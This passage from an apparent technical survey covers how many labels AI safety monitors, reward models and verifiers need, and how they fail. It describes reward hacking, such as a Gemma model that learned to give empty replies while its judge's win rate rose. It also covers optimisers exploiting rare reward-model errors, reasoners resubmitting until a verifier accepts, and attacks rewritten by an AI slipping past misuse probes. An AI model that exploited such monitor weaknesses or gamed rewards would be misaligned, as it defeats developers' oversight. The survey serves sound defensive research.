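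Sorting similarly reduces the number of comparisons needed. To rank 100 answers, a judge has to compare every pair of neighbours in the final ranking, because no other comparison settles their order. A good sorting procedure does this in at most 573 comparisons. Drawing pairs at random, with repeats allowed, takes about 25,600 comparisons on average to cover all the neighbours. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that such savings require a reliable judge who answers queries immediately and one at a time. Developers who send large batches of pairs to human judges often can't meet these requirements.

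Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, used active learning to train a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model at Google DeepMind. Their reward model ends in 100 small networks that each compute a reward from the same internal state. Each network has a part with fixed random weights and a part trained on comparisons between answers. Training brings the 100 predictions together where the comparisons make clear which answer is better. Elsewhere, the random weights keep the predictions apart, so their spread measures how uncertain the reward model is.

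For each prompt, the language model writes 16 answers, which make 120 possible pairs. The 100 networks each predict the probability that the judge prefers one answer to the other, and the algorithm selects the pair whose predictions have the largest variance for labeling. If all 100 networks rate the answers as equally good, each predicts 50% and the variance is 0. If half predict 10% and half predict 90%, the average is still 50%, but the variance is 0.16, and a label would help show which half is right. For a prompt that asked whether a comment was positive or negative, the pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral."

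After every 64 prompts, the algorithm updates the reward model and then the language model, so the next answers come from an improved model. With earlier methods of this kind, performance improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented the collapse by adding a small positive constant to the signal that reinforces each answer.

The pairs were labelled by a simulator instead of people. The simulator was a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, with choices drawn at random from the Bradley–Terry model. The baseline, offline training, collects all its comparisons on the original model's answers before it fits a reward model and optimises the language model. On 1,000 prompts that neither method had trained on, the new algorithm needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000.

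This large saving comes from the combined method. Part of it comes from collecting comparisons on the current model's answers, and Asghari and colleagues give no separate figure for choosing pairs by uncertainty. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect a gain from fresh answers alone, since the number of comparisons needed then grows with ln(1/ε) instead of 1/ε², where ε is the target error. In Asghari and colleagues' experiment, the same simulator supplied the labels and judged the results, so the experiment leaves out any difference between what labellers choose and what developers want. The researchers also developed each algorithm by trial and error, and with human judges those trial runs would have needed additional labels.

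Asghari and colleagues also project that their algorithm with one million labels would match offline training with one billion, a 1,000-fold gain. They extrapolated from the curve 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b), which they fitted to the win rates after n labels, with a and b chosen separately for each algorithm. The training set had only 200,000 prompts, with one comparison for each, so the projection extends the offline curve to 5,000 times as many labels. A tenfold gain at 20,000 labels becomes a 1,000-fold gain at one million only if b is about 2.2 times as large for the new algorithm as for offline training. If it were 1.5 times as large, the gain would be about 70-fold.

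### When random selection does as well

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared active and random selection, both using the same number of labels and fresh answers. They trained models of up to seven billion parameters by direct preference optimisation, with reward models or GPT-5 models as judges. Their active method keeps the prompts on which the language model's answers vary most, then requests labels for the pairs with the largest predicted gap in reward. The table gives percentage win rates against the starting model on the harmlessness task, averaged over three runs. Beaver is a reward model for safety, DeBERTa a weak general one and Skywork a strong one.

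| Model | Beaver, random | Beaver, active | DeBERTa, random | DeBERTa, active | Skywork, random | Skywork, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 86.3 | 87.5 | 73.7 | 96.5 | 77.1 | 72.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 60.2 | 60.5 | 97.9 | 96.7 | 60.9 | 61.5 |
| Gemma-2B | 54.9 | 75.9 | 78.9 | 97.4 | 73.6 | 72.7 |

Active selection was far ahead in three of the nine comparisons, and in the other six the difference was less than 5 points either way. In the three where it was far ahead, some of the models trained on randomly selected examples collapsed. Their accuracy on general benchmarks fell by 10 to 12 points on average and varied even more than that between runs. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, random selection was ahead by 7 points on Llama and 19 on Qwen. Oh and colleagues conclude that active selection may protect fragile models from collapse but doesn't reduce the number of labels needed.

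They also object that each round of active selection took 181 seconds, compared with 9 for random selection. The extra time matters when a program supplies the labels, but three minutes of computing would cost little compared with paying people for a batch of comparisons, so the lack of better results is the stronger objection.

The two results are compatible because the tenfold saving is relative to offline training, while Oh and colleagues compared against random selection that also used fresh answers. They also tested only one way of choosing pairs, and it is questionable. *ActiveDPO* (2025) notes that the reward model may already get pairs with a large predicted gap right, in which case labelling them teaches it little. Choosing pairs on which 100 networks disagree avoids this problem. *ActiveDPO* also reports that selection methods differ less on larger models, and that very noisy data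 should narrow the differences too. It reports that the most useful data depends on the model, so comparisons chosen for one model may be less useful for its successor.

*Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) compares verifiers trained on 256,000 actively selected examples with verifiers trained on 256,000 random ones from the same pool of over a million. The selected examples gave consistently better results on ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in mathematical solutions. This is evidence that selection can improve a verifier for the same number of labels, though it comes from the method's own developers and doesn't show how many random labels would have matched the result. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) reports that reward models trained on a selected 10% of a dataset beat those trained on all of it in over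 67.5% of cases. Those datasets were already labelled, so selection reduced the amount of training data but not the amount of labelling.

### Few positives and many negatives

A developer might have three confirmed cases of deception by a model and thousands of ordinary episodes. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) tested whether the ordinary episodes can partly make up for the shortage of positives, the examples a probe should detect. One task was to detect spam emails using activations from Gemma-2-9B. The other was to detect dishonest answers by Llama-3.3-70B on MASK, a benchmark with prompts that pressure a model to contradict its answers to neutral questions.

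Balanced training used equal numbers of positives and negatives. Imbalanced training used the same positives with 1,750 legitimate emails or 340 honest answers. For most probe designs, the researchers gave the two classes equal total weight, since a probe could otherwise do well by calling everything harmless. The table shows how much imbalanced training changed the results of the five probe designs with the highest AUROC. "Caught" is the change, in percentage points, in the share of positives caught at a 1% false alarm rate.

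| Test data | AUROC, 1–10 positives | Caught, 1–10 positives | AUROC, 50–150 positives | Caught, 50–150 positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | +0.045 | +9.3 | 0.000 | +1.5 |
| MASK | +0.055 | +3.4 | +0.007 | +4.1 |
| Text messages | +0.012 | −3.1 | −0.011 | −5.9 |

A variance calculation explains why the AUROC gains disappear. Suppose a probe scores activations along the line between the average positive and the average negative. If single examples have a variance of σ² in some direction, the estimated difference between the averages has an error variance of σ²(1/p + 1/q) in that direction, with p positives and q negatives. With three of each, the error variance is 0.67σ², and raising the negatives to 1,750 reduces it to 0.33σ². For this probe, adding three positives and three negatives would reduce it by the same amount. With 100 of each, raising the negatives to 1,750 again cuts the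 error variance by nearly half, from 0.02σ² to about 0.011σ², but there was little error left to remove.

The extra negatives take almost no effort to collect. If one episode in 1,000 is harmful, 1,750 unlabelled episodes contain about two harmful ones. A developer could treat all 1,750 as harmless, and the mislabelled ones would do little damage because each episode has very little weight in training.

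On the text messages, which came from a different source than the training emails, imbalanced training reduced the share of spam caught at a 1% false alarm rate, even with 1–10 positives. The many legitimate emails may have trained the probe to recognise normal office email, which is little help with text messages. A developer who expects new kinds of traffic has reason to be cautious about this method.

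Tyagi and Heimersheim also trained spam probes on Qwen3 models of different sizes. Probes on larger models often needed fewer positive examples, especially in the range of 1–10, but on text messages some probes on the 1.7-billion-parameter model beat those on the 4-billion-parameter model.

These results are encouraging for simple concepts such as spam. The researchers kept only emails that the language model classified correctly when asked, and only MASK questions that the model had answered correctly without pressure. A new form of misbehaviour that the monitored model doesn't represent clearly could need many more positive examples.

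### Generating extra positives

Tyagi and Heimersheim also asked GPT-4o-mini to write new spam based on 1–10 real examples. Doubling the number of positives this way raised the AUROC of the five best designs by 0.026 and the share of spam caught at a 1% false alarm rate by 10.4 percentage points, roughly as much as doubling the number of real positives. Using synthetic spam to increase the number of positives ten or twenty times lowered performance, particularly when there were very few real examples.

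A little synthetic data works well here because GPT-4o-mini learned about spam from its own training data. It can realistically vary the subject, offer and wording, so a synthetic email adds information that the real examples lack. But the synthetic emails become repetitive, and the researchers found that some were very similar even after they rejected exact duplicates.

Repetition explains why the gains shrink, but the losses probably have another cause. When developers double the number of positives, half of them are synthetic, and when they increase it twentyfold, 95% are. All the negatives are real. A probe that recognised only GPT-4o-mini's writing style would then catch 95% of the positives in training but be useless on real spam. Developers could make style a less reliable clue by having the same model write harmless examples too. In Checkervarty's work, language models wrote both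 kinds, but more synthetic data still sometimes made a probe worse.

The best amount of synthetic data depends on the probe. Doubling the number of positives worked best for the five best designs, but tripling it worked best on average across all 13. Probes that compare an email with the average positive got much worse with more synthetic data, because repetitive examples shift the average. Probes that use a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts activations into a longer list of features that are mostly zero, kept improving even with ten and twenty times as many positives. On text messages, three to five times as many positives tended to help.

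A team with three real cases can't run such a comparison, so doubling is a sensible default. Doubling may not work for unfamiliar misbehaviour, which a language model may be unable to vary realistically. Tyagi and Heimersheim also warn that a misaligned system might be the only one capable of producing examples of its own misalignment. Developers would then have no easy way to check the quality of those examples.

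### Labels from cheaper judges

Crowd workers, junior staff and language models can label far more examples than experts can, but their labels are only a proxy for the experts' judgement. Simply mixing the two kinds of label can fail. Suppose that when the longer of two answers is worse, experts choose the shorter one 90% of the time and crowd workers choose the shorter one 30% of the time. With 200 expert labels and 20,000 crowd labels on such pairs, the shorter answer is preferred in 30.6% of the combined comparisons. A reward model fitted to them would favour the longer answer even though it is worse.

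Zhu, De Souza and colleagues (2025), in *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?*, give four conditions under which proxy labels reduce the need for expert labels. In their example, a student doctor stands in for an experienced one.

- The student and the expert group patients in the same way, so that two patients who would get the same advice from one would also get the same advice from the other.
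- Every kind of advice that the expert gives is also advice that the student gives to somebody, even if the student gives it to the wrong patients.
- A small number D of continuous quantities is enough to describe the range of advice.
- When the student's advice to two patients is similar, the expert's advice to them doesn't differ by more than a fixed multiple of that difference.

In one example, a student and an expert advise two patients who have headaches every morning. The student blames stress and prescribes painkillers, while the expert orders a blood test. The student makes the same mistake with both patients, so an expert label for one patient also corrects the advice for the other. Developers can therefore train a model on the student's preferences, freeze it, and use expert labels to fit only a small adapter that converts the student's advice into the expert's.

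Crowd workers with no medical training would probably fail the first condition. They might treat a patient whose headache starts on waking and one whose headache starts after work as having the same complaint. A model trained on their preferences could then represent both patients identically, and no adapter could give them different advice, however many expert labels it was trained on.

Zhu and colleagues prove a bound on the number of expert labels that depends on D when the conditions hold. Without proxy labels, the bound depends on the number of dimensions needed to describe prompts, which is much larger. In both cases it grows exponentially with the dimension. Even with D = 2, an error of 0.1 and the other quantities set to 1, the bound exceeds two billion labels, ignoring an unspecified constant. The theorem also assumes that training on proxy labels recovers the shared parts of the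 model perfectly. It is useful for judging whether a proxy is suitable, but not for planning how many expert labels to buy.

The paper's worked example has prompts made of five random numbers, three possible answers and a proxy whose log-probabilities are the expert's divided by five. This proxy always ranks the answers as the expert does, but with less confidence. The example shows that the conditions can hold, but real labellers are unlikely to differ from experts so regularly.

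Developers can also use proxy labels directly and limit how many are wrong. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025) describes a method that mixes AI labels with expert labels and keeps the average labelling error below a chosen limit with high probability. An overall limit is not enough for a monitor, though. If one episode in 1,000 is harmful, an AI labeller that marks every episode harmless would meet a 1% limit but produce a dataset with no positives. Developers would need a separate limit for harmful episodes, and experts would have to find some of those episodes first.

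### What pretraining already provides

Language models learn a great deal about honesty, danger and human wishes before developers train them on any safety labels. The number of labels alignment will need in the long run affects how developers should collect them. Experts can carefully check every label if a few hundred are enough, but if it takes millions, developers have to delegate the work and guard against careless or hostile labellers.

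There are several reasons to expect that few human labels will be needed. Larger pretrained models usually learn a new task from fewer examples. Training may take many rounds, with label quality mattering most in the last few. Models could also do most of the judging themselves, with human labels used only to indicate which judgements to follow. If a model already understands what people intend, telling it to act that way takes very little information. As a rough idea of scale, if pretraining supplied a million candidate concepts and one was exactly right, the bound for a perfect candidate implies that 337 clean examples would be enough to find a concept with an error rate of at most 5%.

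The argument that many labels are needed starts with reinforcement learning, which can take tens of millions of attempts to master a simple video game from scratch because a reward carries little information. Pretraining helps, but models still need labels that specify what people want, and harder, more specialised tasks require more of that information. Methods that let models supervise themselves may be unstable. A model trained to predict exactly how people evaluate it may also find it easier to exploit flaws in the evaluation. Many different models fit the same labels, and some behave badly in situations the labels don't cover.

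Later experiments support the optimistic view that recognising familiar concepts takes few labels. Checkervarty's high-stakes probes needed only about a hundred conversations, and Tyagi and Heimersheim's results suggest that probes on larger models often need fewer positive examples. Oh and colleagues suggest that pretraining also explains why random selection did so well, since a capable model's own answers already provide informative pairs.

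The results for reward models are less favourable. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that larger reward models didn't need substantially fewer comparisons to do better than guessing, and Aouad and colleagues' reward models were still improving at 300,000 comparisons. Pretraining seems to reduce the labels needed to detect a concept much more than those needed to rank outputs under strong optimisation. None of these experiments tested a model that was trying to hide what it was doing, so they provide little evidence about the most worrying cases.

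### Combining the savings and testing the result

Some of these methods work well together. Asghari and colleagues, for example, use fresh answers and choose pairs based on uncertainty. A developer with three confirmed harmful episodes could train on thousands of harmless ones and add one synthetic harmful episode for each real one. Experts could also concentrate on episodes where cheap labellers disagree.

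The savings from these methods don't simply multiply, however. Extra negatives and synthetic positives both compensate for having few real positives, so each helps less when developers already use the other. Active selection may also work badly with cheap labels, because the pairs that are hardest for a reward model are probably the ones cheap labellers most often get wrong. A strong pretrained model needs fewer labels to begin with, so any selection method can save fewer.

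Whatever method developers use to save labels in training, they still need an independent test set with trusted labels. Actively selected episodes are harder than ordinary ones, so error rates measured on them don't apply to normal traffic. A monitor's detection rate on synthetic positives doesn't establish its rate on real ones. Tests that use proxy labels measure only agreement with the proxy, which can be badly misleading. In one of Oh and colleagues' runs, Gemma-2B learned to give shorter and shorter replies until, by step 500, all 16 sampled replies were empty. Its win rate according to the judge it trained on had meanwhile risen above 70%.

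Active selection can greatly reduce the number of labels needed to find harmful episodes without making misses any easier to measure. Suppose a monitor catches 8 of the 10 harmful episodes in a log of 10,000 and raises 100 false alarms. Reviewers can find those eight by labeling the 108 alarms, whereas finding eight by random sampling would take about 8,000 labels. To learn about the two misses, they have to sample the other 9,892 episodes, and a random sample of 500 has only about a 10% chance of including at least one of them.

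Testing can therefore take many more harmful episodes than training. A probe might learn a familiar concept from ten positive examples. If it then catches all three harmful episodes in a test, its miss rate could still be as high as 63% at 95% confidence. Showing that the miss rate is below 1% would take at least 299 new harmful episodes, the same minimum as for an alarm threshold.

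## When new episodes differ from the past ones

A test on 299 harmful episodes puts an upper bound on a monitor's miss rate only for new episodes from the same source, and nearly all the other sample sizes so far depend on the same condition. The source can change when users bring new tasks, when attackers change their requests, or when developers update the monitored model, which changes the activations that a probe takes as input. Training a policy against a reward model also changes the source, because the policy learns to produce outputs that the reward model overrates.

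The damage depends on how much more common the change makes the episodes that the scorer gets wrong. Suppose a monitor misses every harmful episode of one kind. If that kind makes up 1 in 500 past harmful episodes, it adds 0.2 percentage points to the miss rate, and if it grows to 1 in 10, it adds 10 points. If losses are never negative and no episode becomes more than r times as common, the expected loss grows by at most a factor of r. A change in users may keep r fairly small, but an optimiser can make a rare output thousands of times more common. After a model update, a probe may receive activations that never occurred before, in which case no finite r applies.

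### How a tiny average error can lose all the reward

Suppose the possible answers to a request have true rewards between 0 and 0.9. One answer has a true reward of 0, but the reward model gives it a score of 1. Every other score is correct. If the bad answer appeared in one of 10,000 past episodes, the reward model's average error over those episodes is 0.0001. As with the one-in-10,000 catastrophe, a test on 1,000 random episodes would probably miss that answer. But an optimiser that selects the highest-scoring answer will choose it every time, because no other answer scores above 0.9. The average error on the chosen answers is then 1, and the true reward is 0 instead of 0.9.

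Regret is the true reward that a policy loses compared with the best policy. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues (2025) divide it by the difference between the best and worst policies, so that it lies between 0 and 1. The optimiser in the example has a regret of 1. They call a source of training data safe if, whenever a reward model's average error is at most ε (as a share of the range of true rewards), any policy that is optimal for that reward model has a regret below a limit L.

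Low error does guarantee low regret when the source includes every possible action in every situation and ε is small enough. It is enough that

ε < ((1 − γ)/√2) × (range of returns/range of rewards) × D_min × L.

D_min is the probability of the rarest combination of situation and action in the training data. A return is the total reward over an episode, with later rewards reduced by the discount factor γ. If the best policy earns the highest reward at every step and the worst policy earns the lowest, the terms for γ and the two ranges cancel, leaving ε < D_min × L/√2.

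With D_min = 1/10,000 and L = 0.1, the average error has to be below about 0.000007. Confirming this at 95% confidence takes about 424,000 test examples on which the reward model makes no errors. Fluri and colleagues prove that the condition is tight up to a factor of √2, so a better proof couldn't relax it much. The condition can't be met in practice for a language model. If each word of a 100-word answer has at least ten possible values, there are at least 10^100 answers, and the rarest has a probability of at most 10^(−100).

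The guarantee fails whenever some policy has a regret of at least L and the situations and actions it produces make up less than a share ε of the training data. A reward model can then give that policy's actions the highest possible score and be right about everything else. Its average error stays below ε, yet the bad policy is optimal under that reward model. Fluri and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests. A harmful answer can come in many styles, and at least one of them is likely to be so rare in the training data that overrating it barely changes the average error.

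Choosing the training data more carefully may not help. Suppose ε is 0.01 and more than 100 bad policies have no situations and actions in common. Their shares of the training data can't add up to more than 100%, so at least one has a share below 1%, which makes every possible source of data unsafe.

Many developers add a penalty for moving away from the original model. With such a penalty, a small enough ε guarantees that the trained policy has less regret than the original model, as long as the original isn't already optimal for the true reward minus the penalty. This is a modest guarantee if the original model was poor. The failure also remains possible, but the reward model must overrate the bad outputs by enough to outweigh the penalty. Those outputs must therefore be rarer, with a share of at most ε/(1 + C), where C is a constant that depends on the environment, the penalty and the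 limit on regret.

These are worst-case results. A source counts as unsafe if a single bad reward model is possible, even one that training would almost never produce, and Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that deep learning usually does better than the worst case. They call their results weak evidence that current methods are too immature for high-stakes use. That seems right as a prediction of what will happen in practice, but the results are a strong reason not to treat a low test error as proof that optimisation is safe. In Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments, true reward eventually fell as selection became stronger, which shows that ordinary training can produce harmful errors of this general kind.

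### Verifiers that a reasoner can try again

A reasoner that learns where a verifier rejected its solution can change that step and resubmit. If the verifier wrongly accepts 1% of faulty chains, the chance that it accepts at least one of 100 independent faulty chains is 63%. The real chance could be higher or lower, because revised chains come from a different source than the training chains. Balcan and colleagues point out that the verifier's own feedback can cause this change, and their bound for simple verifiers doesn't cover it.

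They therefore define a stronger goal. The verifier must reject every faulty chain on all but a fraction ε of new problems. The problems must still come from the same source as before, but the reasoner can submit any solution, including one that nobody has written yet.

Gold-standard solutions make this goal easy to reach. Suppose each training problem comes with all of its correct solutions, and there are only a few. At every point in a correct solution, developers can replace the next step with each of the other possible steps and label the result faulty. One correct solution of 50 steps, with 1,000 possible steps at each point, gives 49,950 faulty chains without any further human work.

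These chains are enough to expose any mistake a verifier makes on the problem. A verifier that accepts a faulty chain must also accept that chain's first departure from the correct solutions, which is one of the generated examples. So the earlier formula for simple verifiers still applies, but it counts problems instead of chains. With K = 1,000 candidates, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, developers need 991 problems.

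For a class of verifiers with VC dimension d, the number of problems required is of order (1/ε)(d ln(kTS) + ln(1/δ)), where k is the maximum number of correct solutions per problem, T is the number of steps and S is the number of possible steps. This number grows only logarithmically with S, so it stays manageable even when S is enormous, but the amount of computing does not. If a step is ten tokens long and each token has 100,000 possible values, developers would have to generate about 10^50 faulty continuations at each point. The verifier also rejects every correct solution that is missing from the gold standard, which makes the method a poor fit for a coding agent that can fix a bug in many ways.

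When problems have many correct solutions, developers may see only one of them per problem, chosen at random. Balcan and colleagues then ask for a verifier that still rejects every faulty chain on most problems but accepts only a share 1 − η of the correct ones. Their method keeps all the candidate verifiers that accept every solution in the training data. It accepts a new chain only if all of these candidates accept it. The perfect verifier is always among them, so the method never accepts a faulty chain. It accepts enough correct chains once

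n ≥ (K ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(ηε).

K is no longer inside a logarithm. With the same numbers as before and η = 0.1, the formula gives about 696,000 solutions instead of 991 problems.

A simple example shows why no method can avoid this in general. All the possible chains for one problem are divided into 1,000 groups, and one unknown group is faulty. Each of 1,000 verifiers rejects a different group and accepts the others. A correct solution rules out only the verifier that rejects its group. After 250 correct solutions, at least 750 groups remain unseen, and any of them could be the faulty one. A verifier that accepts half the correct chains must accept some from at least 250 unseen groups, so it accepts a faulty chain with probability at least one third.

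The difficulty comes from having only correct solutions. A single chain labelled faulty would identify the faulty group at once.

The exception is a class of verifiers that is closed under intersection, which means that for any two verifiers in the class, the rule "accept only if both accept" is also in the class. For example, if there are 20 possible kinds of step and each verifier permits some subset of them, there are about a million verifiers, but the amount of data needed grows with the number of kinds of step. Developers only have to list the kinds of step that have appeared in correct solutions and reject any chain that contains another kind. A monitor could use a list of permitted tool calls in the same way, but it would fail if an agent could do harm by combining calls that are each permitted.

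All these guarantees assume that the class contains a perfect verifier and that the gold standard is correct. They also don't cover new kinds of problems, which a deployed system will eventually encounter.

### A misuse probe on production-scale inputs

Kramár and colleagues give one of the most detailed public accounts of how probes perform on new kinds of input. They built probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The training set contained only 3,175 examples: 1,928 short attack prompts, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 multi-turn attacks. Cybersecurity experts selected and labelled the short attacks. The harmless prompts included ordinary traffic from one Google product, with personal information removed. The multi-turn attacks were synthetic.

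The tests were deliberately different from the training data. The harmless test traffic consisted of coding requests from another Google product, while the harmless prompts used to set the threshold were unrelated to coding. The very long test prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens.

The table compares four classifiers. The attention probe averages over the whole prompt and learns how much weight to give each token. A second version was also trained on long prompts. The rolling probe, which Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments, takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest one. The last column shows Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to detect misuse. All figures are percentages.

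| Test inputs | Attention probe | Attention probe, long training | Rolling probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *False alarms* | | | | |
| Ordinary coding requests | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Harmless security questions | 10.1 | 7.0 | 6.7 | 14.1 |
| Harmless security conversations | 3.3 | 4.9 | 11.5 | 19.7 |
| Very long harmless prompts | 0.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| *Misses* | | | | |
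| Short attacks | 10.0 | 9.4 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Attacks over several turns | 35.9 | 29.3 | 26.3 | 13.5 |
| Attacks in very long prompts | 87.9 | 1.3 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| Known jailbreaks | 2.4 | 3.3 | 2.4 | 8.7 |
| Attacks rewritten by an AI model | 43.4 | 35.5 | 42.5 | 20.7 |

The attention probe missed 10% of short attacks but 88% of attacks in very long prompts. Training on long prompts cut the 88% to 1.3%, but cost 22 times as much. The rolling probe did almost as well without any long training examples, because it uses the highest average over ten tokens, which a short harmful passage affects more than it affects an average over a million. A better design can therefore handle a change in the inputs without more data, and can be much cheaper.

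Neither remedy helped much with attacks that an AI model had rewritten. The rolling probe missed 42.5% of them, about five times its miss rate on ordinary short attacks. Yet it missed fewer known jailbreaks than plain attacks, perhaps because jailbreak wording is itself suspicious. Developers therefore can't predict from one kind of change how a probe will handle another.

The false alarm rates for harmless security conversations are imprecise. Every published one is a multiple of 1/61, so the test probably included only 61 of these conversations. If so, the rolling probe's 11.5% corresponds to seven false alarms, and the true rate could be between about 5% and 22%.

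A false alarm rate of 0.7% on ordinary coding requests, or 7,000 per million, may also be too high for a large service. The Anthropic system that Cunningham and colleagues describe raised at most 500 false alarms per million exchanges, even if every flag was wrong. The two figures come from different traffic and different kinds of harm, so they don't show which system is better.

Kramár and colleagues reduced the error further by passing prompts with middling probe scores to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Passing on about 8% of prompts gave a lower weighted error than using the probe or Gemini alone, although the error bars are wide. This helps with new kinds of prompt only if they get middling scores, so a new attack with a confidently low score would still be missed. The researchers say that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

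### When developers update the monitored model

A probe's weights correspond to particular directions in a model's activations. If an update to the model moves the information the probe uses to other directions, the same weights give less accurate scores, even if the users and their requests haven't changed.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and tested the same probes after up to twelve updates to the models. Some updates quantised the model, storing its numbers with fewer bits to save memory. Others used LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains small additions to the weights, or QLoRA, which does the same on a quantised model.

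Quantisation did little harm to the probes. The median AUROC fell by 0.002 to 0.006, depending on the method, and at most 3.3% of tests showed a drop of 0.05 or more. LoRA fine-tuning lowered the median by 0.037, and 43% of tests showed a drop that large. QLoRA lowered it by 0.057, and 54% of tests did. About one in seven probes on fine-tuned models ended with an AUROC below 0.70, which Duan treats as unusable.

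The results also depended on what the probe detects. The table gives medians over all the updates. "Caught" is the share of positive examples that the probe catches at a 1% false alarm rate.

| Probe detects | AUROC before | Change in AUROC | Change in caught, points | Tests with a drop of 0.05 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | −10.0 | 36% |
| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | −11.7 | 21% |
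| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | −6.7 | 57% |
| Unsafe requests among safe lookalikes | 0.993 | −0.005 | −3.3 | 8% |

The AUROC of the high-stakes probes fell only slightly, but they detected far fewer cases, as in the earlier bell-curve example. Probes for personal information degraded the most, possibly because some of the fine-tuning trained the models to handle such information differently.

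Duan's 2,520 tests are far from independent. They cover 84 combinations of model, probe target and update, each tested at six layers with five training samples. The published confidence intervals are too narrow because they assume the tests are independent. The contrast between quantisation and fine-tuning is large enough to hold even with wider intervals. But Duan tested only two small models, so the results can't establish how fast probes degrade on a large one.

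Duan could often repair the damage without new labels. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and fitted a linear map from the new activations to the old ones, so that the old probe could score the mapped activations. All 111 probes that needed repair either recovered at least half the lost AUROC or ended above 0.70. This was a lenient test, but many probes recovered much more. The best repairs brought the personal-information probes to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. The method requires developers to keep the old model, or at least its activations on the chosen prompts.

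Fitting a new probe on the updated model also worked, recovering a median of 98% of the lost AUROC in 42 tests. Each target had at most 700 labelled training prompts. Duan's repair procedure included a step that used a few new labels, but no probe needed it, so the study doesn't show the smallest number of labels that would restore a stale probe.

Many monitors could need no new labelled episodes after a model update. Duan's probes classify prompts, and a dangerous request remains dangerous whichever model receives it. Developers can therefore run the old labelled prompts through the new model and fit a probe to the new activations. They can reset the alarm threshold in the same way, using the 99 or 299 harmless episodes that a 1% false-alarm target requires. Probes that classify the model's own conduct, such as whether it lied, are harder to refit. The updated model writes different replies,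 so developers have to either get those labelled or train on old replies that the new model might never write.

Refitting a probe doesn't always fully restore its score. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested a probe for information that a model keeps track of in its context, as the model went through reinforcement learning on a coding reward. The original probe's score fell at every checkpoint, from 0.864 to 0.714. A probe refitted at each checkpoint still fell to 0.792, so refitting recovered about half the loss. The rest may have occurred because the later model represents the information less clearly, but the experiment can't separate that from other causes.

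Training can also make a concept easier to detect. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) fitted truth probes to successive versions of OLMo-3, an open model. With a million labels, the error on the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 0.286 early in pre-training to 0.111 in the finished base model. Later fine-tuning lowered the error further at every number of labels. An old probe may be becoming less accurate while a new one would work better than before, so developers have a reason to refit even when the old probe still passes its tests.

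Some designs lose less performance than others as the model changes. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) compares probes that predict whether a model will solve a task. One design kept an AUROC of about 0.75 on much later checkpoints, while another's fell from 0.67 to 0.56.

### Testing three remedies

Developers can address these problems by training on a wider range of episodes, continuing to collect labels and limiting how hard they optimise, but each remedy works against only some kinds of change.

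Training on a wider range of episodes works well for the kinds that developers know about. Training on long prompts nearly eliminated the attention probe's misses on long attacks. Checkervarty's probes also learned quickly from real examples of each added kind and eventually reached an AUROC of 0.99 or more on it. But Kramár and colleagues' rolling probe still missed 26% of multi-turn attacks after training on 41 of them. Those 41 were only 1.3% of the training set, so they may have had too little weight, and synthetic attacks may also have varied less than real conversations.

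Coverage can't deal with kinds that nobody has listed, which is a much bigger problem for instruction probes than for high-stakes ones.

When developers train a policy by trusting a reward model's scores, Fluri and colleagues' result about bad policies seems to rule out coverage as a solution, since there can be more ways to be bad than any dataset can cover. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao's pessimistic policy needs data only on good outputs. It is the better answer in theory, but developers can't yet run it exactly on large networks.

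New labels are most useful after optimisation has found an error. In the earlier example, a developer would need about 30,000 random past episodes for a 95% chance of seeing the overrated answer. Once the policy gives that answer every time, the first new label reveals the error, and the developer can correct the reward model and train again. However, if the reward model overrates 100 different answers, the policy may move from one to the next, and removing them all could take 100 rounds of labelling and retraining. This is acceptable during training in a closed environment, but not if each round does real harm.

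Refitting a monitor may also be enough to keep it usable when developers train a model against it. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models against detectors of harmful content, then fitted a new linear probe to each version using the same labelled data as before. The new probes had AUROCs close to those on the original model. In one of three training schedules, where the researchers retrained the detector, some later layers became harder to monitor. The main comparison used 250 examples of each class from the same source as the training data, so it shows that harmful and harmless text remained distinguishable on average. It doesn't rule out that the model learned to produce a few harmful outputs that the probe misses.

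A limit on optimisation gives the clearest guarantee when it caps how much more likely any output can become. Choosing the best of n answers makes no answer more than n times as likely, so the average error on the chosen answers is at most n times the original average. In the example with an error of 0.0001, the best of 100 answers is the overrated answer at most 1% of the time, which reduces reward by at most 0.009.

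A limit on KL divergence is weaker, because a policy can use all of the allowed divergence to make one output more likely. Choosing the best of 1,600 answers gives a divergence of about 6.4 and would produce the overrated answer about 15% of the time. Another policy with the same divergence could produce that answer about 76% of the time, and one with a divergence of 9.2 could always produce it. Developers who use a KL penalty should therefore also check which outputs have become much more common than they were in the original model. Any such limit also restricts the gain in true reward, because under the square-root-log law the maximum gain falls as the allowed divergence shrinks.

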